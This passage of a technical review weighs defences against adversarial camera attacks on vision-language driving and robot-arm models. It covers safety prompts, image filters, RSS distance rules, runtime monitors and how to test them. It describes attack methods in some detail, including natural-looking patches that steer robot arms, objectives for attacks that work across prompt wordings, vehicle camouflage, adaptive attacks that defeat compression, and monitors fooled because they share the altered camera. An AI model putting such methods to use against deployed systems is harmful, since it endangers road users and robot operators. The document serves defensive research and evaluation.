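Filters designed for faint noise have little to remove from a printed patch. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked two robot-arm models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, with patches that look like ordinary pictures. They adjusted each patch to make the arm freeze or move in a chosen direction, using an image-generating model to keep the patch looking natural. With full access to OpenVLA, they made 77 per cent of tasks fail with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, and 99 per cent with one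 covering 5 per cent.

Under attack, OpenVLA still failed 90 per cent of its tasks after the strongest JPEG compression tested, and π0-FAST failed all of them. With bit-depth reduction or added random noise instead, the attacked models failed 98 to 100 per cent of their tasks. Without an attack or a filter, OpenVLA failed 23 per cent and π0-FAST failed 14 per cent.

These failure rates could exaggerate how well the attack survived, because heavy compression may itself cause failures. A better measure is the share of movements that matched the attacker's target. Han and colleagues found that this share stayed close to its level without a defence for most filters, and fell most under the strongest JPEG compression and bit-depth settings. So in most cases the attacker still controlled the arm after filtering.

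This is probably because the patches had less fine texture than those from three older attacks, so a filter that removes fine texture leaves most of the pattern intact. Covering the suspicious area, as NutVLM does, suits patches better, but the software has to find the patch first, which is harder when it looks like an ordinary poster. The robot arms used a fixed camera, so the exact rates may not carry over to a car that approaches a patch from a distance.

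### Repair, harm, delay and proof

A safety prompt has an advantage over filters that blur small objects because it leaves the image untouched, but it can still do harm on clean input. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, gave LMDrive its scene information as a long chain of perception, prediction and planning questions in DriveLM's format, the driving score fell from 32.54 to 5.63. A compressed version scored 28.82, while plain sentences with the same kind of information raised the score to 42.67. The format of added text can evidently matter more than its purpose, so a long safety prompt in an unfamiliar format could be worse than none.

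| | Safety prompt | Image filter | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can repair | Too little weight on evidence that survived the attack | Fine noise, before the model reads the image | A command that breaks a measurable rule, whatever the cause |
| What it can't repair | Evidence missing from the visual tokens | Detail the noise has destroyed, and many printed patches | A wrong decision that stays within the limits |
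| Effect without an attack | Unknown for Text-Scene and Text-Chain | From −6.88 to +0.52 points on Dolphins | From −10.47 to +1.56 points on LMDrive |
| Delay | A few more tokens to read | Short for JPEG; an extra network for NRP | Well under a millisecond for a simple rule |
| What a developer can prove | That the sentence was in the prompt | That the filter processed the image | That the command obeyed the rule, given correct measurements |

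The last row of the table matters most to a manufacturer that has to show its car is safe. An engineer can use a log to show that the words "avoid collision risks" were in the prompt, but not that the model followed them. With an output limit, the engineer can inspect the code and show that no command above the cap reached the wheels, though it is harder to decide which rule is worth enforcing.

### A distance rule

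The cap on LMDrive's steering took no account of the traffic. A stronger limit depends on what is around the car. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed in 2017. It starts from the legal idea of a duty of care, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, and turns it into safe distances based on speeds, response times and braking ability. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

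d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car may brake as hard as b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

If both cars travel at 50 km/h, with a response time ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 25 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 2.7 metres, so a driving model that responds slowly needs a much larger gap.

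Software can then correct any command that breaks the rule. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, by Li and colleagues, describes the usual method:

safe action = the action in the safe set that is closest to the model's action

If the model outputs a command to accelerate and the safe set contains only braking at 3 metres per second squared or more, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The survey reports that fast filters of this kind can run about 100 times a second, while monitors that use a language model run about once a second. The survey also warns that repeated corrections can push a robot into situations unlike those in the model's training, where the model's next decisions may be worse.

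The rule needs final control of the car, because a correct warning can be useless if other software can overrule it. In a simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), animals crossed the road and RSS required braking. The software then scored the driving model's own plan above the braking plan, and the car drove on. It braked later but still had collisions. In another encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the car with RSS finished without a collision, while the car without it hit the pedestrian. These two examples don't show how often either outcome occurs.

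### When supervision makes driving worse

An output limit that overrides the model can also do harm. Li and colleagues tested two monitors on LMDrive with no attack, over 16 simulated routes that included night, rain and fog. They repeated each condition five times.

One monitor braked hard whenever the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, fell below 2 seconds. On a version of LMDrive with extra safety training, this monitor reduced the driving score from 32.49 to 22.02. Route completion fell from 44.9 to 33.7 per cent, and the infraction score fell from 0.754 to 0.658, which means the car committed more violations. The car kept stopping and restarting on false alarms until the simulator ended the run.

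Such a rule can fire too early. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 km/h reaches the 2-second threshold about 17 metres away. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop in less than 12 metres, so a careful driver might not have started braking yet. A monitor that accounted for how hard the car would have to brake and whether the two paths crossed should cause fewer false alarms.

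The other monitor was meant to take over if LMDrive's path disagreed with a turn command before a junction, or if the car got stuck. It never took over in 96 logged runs. This is surprising because LMDrive completed only about half of each route, so the checks may not have worked as intended.

The monitor's software still affected the driving because it permanently capped steering at 0.8 and throttle at 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. The original LMDrive had a driving score of 32.54 without the caps and 34.10 with them. This 1.56-point gain is within the variation between runs, but it is close to the 1.39 points that Wang and colleagues' output rules gained under attack. A steering cap may therefore make LMDrive slightly steadier in general without protecting it against an attacker.

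With better text input, the caps lowered the score instead of raising it. The version with extra safety training scored 40.45 with detailed descriptions of the hazards around it, and 35.74 with the caps added. According to Li and colleagues, the descriptions led the model to steer sharply around hazards, and the caps cut these manoeuvres short. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

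A safety prompt could run into the same problem. If the instruction "avoid collision risks" made a model swerve in time to miss a pedestrian, a fixed steering cap might limit the swerve so much that the car hit the pedestrian anyway. A developer who uses both defences needs to test them together, but Wang and colleagues tested each only on its own.

### Monitors that share the camera

Runtime monitors check a driving system while it operates. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews several types, including some that compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and some that look for unfamiliar inputs. Its own monitor checks whether the path matches the model's written reasoning. This could catch a model that writes that the car will stop and then plans a path that keeps going, but not a mistake that appears in both the reasoning and the path.

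A second vision-language model can look for dangers that are hard to express as a distance. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running one beside the main driving system once or twice a second and handing control to a fail-safe when it detects a problem. Each check takes about half a second. At one check per second, a hazard that appears just after a check begins triggers the alarm about 1.5 seconds later, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 21 metres. Such a monitor could notice that a road is closed, but it is too slow to react to a child who runs out in front of the car.

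Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the planned path onto the front camera image and has a vision-language model judge whether it will lead to a collision. The developer chooses the acceptable rate of missed dangers, α, and the monitor has to satisfy

P(no warning | the path is unsafe) ≤ α

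The general method is to collect paths known to be unsafe, score them with the model, and set the alarm threshold so that no more than a share α would go undetected. With α = 0.05, the monitor would miss at most 5 per cent of unsafe paths on average. This is a much stronger guarantee than anyone can give for a safety prompt. But such guarantees normally assume that the roads ahead resemble the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker who alters the camera image breaks that assumption, and the monitor receives the same altered image as the driving model.

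Distance rules have this weakness too. If the car in front is 15 metres away and an attack makes the camera system report 30, the gap passes the RSS calculation above even though it is 10 metres too short.

### Independent sensing

The remedy is to measure distances with a sensor that the attacker hasn't altered. Suppose a camera system and a LiDAR system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. If the car brakes when either one detects an obstacle, it misses only one in a million. If an attack completely blinds the cameras, the car misses one in 1,000, but the LiDAR still detects the rest. Using both systems also causes more false alarms, because the car brakes when either one detects an obstacle that isn't there.

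An independent channel has to be able to stop the car by itself. Adding a LiDAR to a driving model doesn't provide such a channel. In LMDrive, the same network combined the laser data with the altered camera images, and the attack still lowered the model's score.

Mobileye describes its own perception system in these terms, with a camera-only subsystem and a separate one that uses LiDAR. In *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), an account of a speech by its chief executive, the company also says it wants a vision-language model to act as an adviser. The model runs slowly and advises the planner about complicated scenes, but it doesn't control the vehicle or produce a path. A faster system under formal safety rules controls everything that affects safety, so no generative models are "in the safety loop".

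This is a vendor's description of its own product, and the company gives no results against camera attacks. The design still makes sense given the other evidence. If the fast system works as described, an attack on the vision-language model could cause a poor choice of lane or a needless wait, but the distance rules would still apply. However, the fast system has cameras of its own, which an attacker could target. A safety prompt would add little protection in such a car, because the vision-language model no longer decides whether the car brakes for a pedestrian.

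## What if the attacker expects the safety prompt?

An attacker who expects a safety prompt can probably cancel much of its benefit, because the wording is fixed and the attacker can prepare the altered image with that wording in the model's prompt. No one seems to have published a test of this on a driving model. The closest evidence comes from attacks designed to work across several wordings of a question. These attacks weakened as the wording varied, but did more damage than attacks tuned to one wording.

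### One image change for many wordings

An ordinary attack looks for the image change that makes a wrong answer most likely for one particular prompt. To cover several wordings, the attacker adds up the results for all of them:

maximise Σ_v Σ_t log p( wrong answer | v + δ, t ), with δ no larger than ε

Here v runs over the camera frames, t runs over the wordings, and p is the probability that the model gives the wrong answer. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this objective for an attack called ADvLM. The team included Wang and several of the researchers who tested Text-Scene.

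The logarithm heavily penalises any wording for which the attack fails. In this invented example, an attacker has to choose between two image changes:

| | p with wording 1 | p with wording 2 | p with wording 3 | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −4.0 |
| Change B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.7 |

An attacker who doesn't know the wording should choose B. One who knows that the car always uses wording 1 should choose A, which is much more likely to work. A fixed safety prompt gives the attacker this advantage once its wording leaks. Even if the wording stays secret, the attacker can guess several likely versions and include them all in the sum.

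Research on general vision-language models has tested how well an attack image prepared with some prompts works with others. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, found that an image prepared with one prompt worked poorly with others. Using more prompts helped, but the improvement levelled off after about ten. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the work on OpenFlamingo, the model on which Dolphins is built. They tried to make the model answer "unknown" to prompts that the attacker hadn't used. The attack succeeded 29 per cent of the time when they prepared the image with one prompt, 61 per cent with several, and 77 per cent with Luo's full method, which also adjusts the prompts during preparation to make them harder to overcome.

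The attacker doesn't need a list of the victim's real questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, prepared images using 40 per cent of a set of generated questions and tested them on the rest. One image change was meant to make the model answer in Spanish. MiniGPT-4 answered in Spanish for 80 per cent of the new questions, LLaVA for 21 per cent and InstructBLIP for 37 per cent. None of them did so without the attack.

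A moving car is a harder target because its camera image keeps changing. When Luo and colleagues changed both the prompt and the picture, attack success fell to nearly zero. This method would also be too slow to prepare noise for each frame during a drive, since Mittal and colleagues needed more than six hours for 50 images, or about seven minutes each. ADvLM reduces the problem by including several frames in the sum, but an attacker still has to find one change that works for many frames and many wordings.

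### What rewording did to four attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested ADvLM and three other attacks on DriveLM. They had GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI, reword each question without changing its meaning, then averaged the scores over one, three or five versions. The table shows how many points each attack took off the final score.

| Wordings per question | PGD | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | ADvLM |
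|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.06 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 16.97 |
| 3 | 7.65 | 2.01 | 1.65 | 11.01 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.67 | 6.62 |

PGD, the standard attack, lost nearly half of its effect with three wordings and almost all of it with five. ADvLM weakened too, but with five wordings it still lowered the score by four times as many points as PGD did.

Two of these figures look doubtful. ADvLM's loss is given as 11.01, but its scores, 56.79 and 44.78, differ by 12.01. PGD's 1.67 is a more serious problem. If the original question is one of the five versions and still loses 14.06 points, it alone adds 2.8 points to the average loss, so the noise would have to improve the answers to the other versions to bring the average down to 1.67. PGD's attacked score is also identical to AnyAttack's, 55.49, which suggests a copying error. The drop from 14.06 to 7.65 is more plausible, as it would mean that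 the two new wordings lost about 4.4 points each, a third as much as the original.

ADvLM's results suggest a limit to what one image change can do. The losses add up to 33 or 36 points with three prompt wordings, depending on which figure is right, and to 33 with five. If the five wordings include the earlier three, the two extra ones added almost nothing to the total. The image change may therefore have worked for a few wordings and failed for others. This would help a manufacturer whose prompt the attacker did not expect, but not one whose prompt the attacker had included when designing the image change.

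### Why a neutral rewording is a necessary comparison

The PGD results show how a safety prompt could be credited with an improvement that comes from rewording alone. Going from one wording to three removed 6.4 points of damage, although the new versions contained no safety advice. If a developer had added "avoid collision risks" to the question instead, the score might have recovered just as much, because the noise no longer matched the prompt. A test against this kind of attack therefore has to compare the safety prompt with both the original question and a neutral rewording.

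Rewording the safety prompt should have less effect on the attack by Wang and colleagues, who computed their noise mainly on CLIP and without the victim's prompt. AttackVLM and AnyAttack, both built for attackers without access to the target model, fit this expectation. Going from one wording to five reduced their damage by only 0.66 and 0.21 points, respectively. But they did so little damage with one wording that it could not have fallen much further.

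This makes it less likely that Text-Scene's gain on LMDrive came from the extra text disrupting noise tuned to the original prompt. The gain could still come from how the wording affects LMDrive itself, whose driving score can change by many points when someone paraphrases a navigation command.

### Attacks that leave out the prompt

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that is computed without the prompt. It covers a simulated vehicle with a pattern designed to make the outputs of the vision encoder, and of the layer that connects it to the language model, as different as possible from those for a normal vehicle. The damage occurs before the model combines the image with the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to know the prompt's wording.

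On Dolphins, the camouflage succeeded in 78 per cent of planning tests, 56 per cent of prediction tests and 28 per cent of perception tests. A random pattern never succeeded. The success rate fell from 78 to 56 per cent when the camera was 10 metres away instead of 5. The attack works mainly when the attacker has the model's weights.

Kong and colleagues call the attack independent of the text, but they tested it on different driving tasks, not on reworded prompts or safety prompts. A safety prompt might still help, because the attack has a low success rate on perception. If Dolphins can often still describe the scene correctly, the tokens may contain enough evidence for a better plan.

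Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, list varied wording, such as "slow down" and "reduce speed", among the main difficulties of attacking driving models. Noise that they prepared on other models changed Dolphins' answers in 46 to 47 per cent of cases on two sets of driving videos. They measured change by word overlap, so some of the new answers may have been harmless.

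### Could the car vary its prompt?

A manufacturer could try to surprise the attacker by using a different safety sentence for each journey. The ADvLM results suggest that this would help somewhat, since even an attack prepared for varied wording did less damage as the number of wordings grew. But if the list of sentences leaked, the attacker could prepare for all of them, and the kind of camouflage Kong and colleagues used doesn't depend on the list.

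Varying the prompt would also make the car harder to test. The manufacturer would have to check how the car drives with every sentence on the list, because one bad sentence could do harm on ordinary journeys. Five sentences would need five times as much testing as one, and the protection might still disappear if someone copied the file containing the list.

### Image filters and the adaptive attacker

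An attacker can also anticipate image-side defences, but they can remain partly effective. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, a model that controls a robot arm, with a patch on the robot's gripper that covered about 2 per cent of the wrist camera's image. The patch made the robot fail at 99.8 per cent of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 3.7 per cent for a patch of random colours.

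JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2 per cent. Tae and Lee then designed a new patch with the compression in place, as an adaptive attacker would, and the rate rose to 28.7 per cent. Compression was still far better than nothing, but a test with only the original patch would have made it look like an almost complete defence.

Adapting to compression can be easier for the attacker. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, one attack made MiniGPT-4 give positive answers 44 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for clean images. Compression lowered the rate to 23 per cent. When the attacker used a visible patch instead of faint noise, the rate was 52 per cent even with compression.

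A safety prompt may hold up less well than image compression against an attacker who expects the defence. Compression destroys fine patterns even if the attacker knows about it, so the attacker has fewer useful changes to choose from. A prompt affects only how the model responds to the image, so the attacker can search every possible image change for one that works with the prompt in place.

Attackers who adapted to the defence also often succeeded in tests on language models and web agents. Their average success rate was about 42 per cent in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). It was 92 per cent in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), which included prompt-based defences.

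### How to test a safety prompt properly

The six-condition repeat of the LMDrive experiment has the model drive in a simulator with no added text, a neutral sentence or the safety prompt, each on clean images and under a fixed attack. A sound test would also run each of the three text options under an attack adapted to it, for nine conditions in total.

The researchers should prepare the fixed attack without any added text and use it unchanged in all three text conditions. They should prepare the adapted attack separately for each kind of text, with the same noise limit and the same amount of computation. Otherwise, the model with the safety prompt might do worse only because the attack on it was allowed more noise or computation.

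The adapted attack also needs two versions, because a safety prompt could help against one and make the other worse. One version should try to make the car drive into a hazard, and the other to make it stop on a clear road. The simulator tracks the position of every obstacle, so software can count a stop as needless when neither traffic nor a signal requires it.

The next table shows invented results for 100 drives on blocked roads, where the car could crash, and 100 on clear roads, where it could stop needlessly.

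| Text | Collisions, clean images | Collisions, fixed attack | Collisions, adapted attack | Needless stops, clean images | Needless stops, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| Neutral sentence | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| Safety prompt | 2 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 27 |

Counting only collisions under the fixed attack overstates the value of this safety prompt. It prevents 8 of those 20 collisions, but the neutral sentence prevents 6, so the safety content accounts for only 2. Against the adapted attack, the safety prompt prevents only 2 collisions, and it adds 12 needless stops when the attacker tries to halt the car. It also causes 3 extra needless stops when there is no attack.

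A combined score can hide such differences. In closed-loop tests, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that LMDrive's infraction score was almost the same under PGD (0.608) and ADvLM (0.599). But the measure of collisions with other vehicles was about twice as high under ADvLM (2.95) as under PGD (1.45), compared with 0.83 without an attack. They also reported red-light violations and driving off the road separately, but not needless stops.

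Zhang, Wang and colleagues averaged five runs for each condition. Under the more pessimistic estimate for LMDrive, each condition needs 36 runs, so nine conditions would take 324, and the second version of the adapted attack would add 108. Using the same routes and traffic settings in every condition would remove some of the variation and might reduce the number of runs needed.

*DRIFT* shows that a small team can include several of these checks. Tae and Lee tested a random patch, which serves the same purpose as a neutral sentence, and repeated their main tests with three random seeds. They also tested the robot with compression but no attack, and it still completed 71 to 100 per cent of its tasks. The equivalent check for a safety prompt uses clean images and needs no attack, so a developer could run it first and drop any sentence that makes ordinary driving worse.
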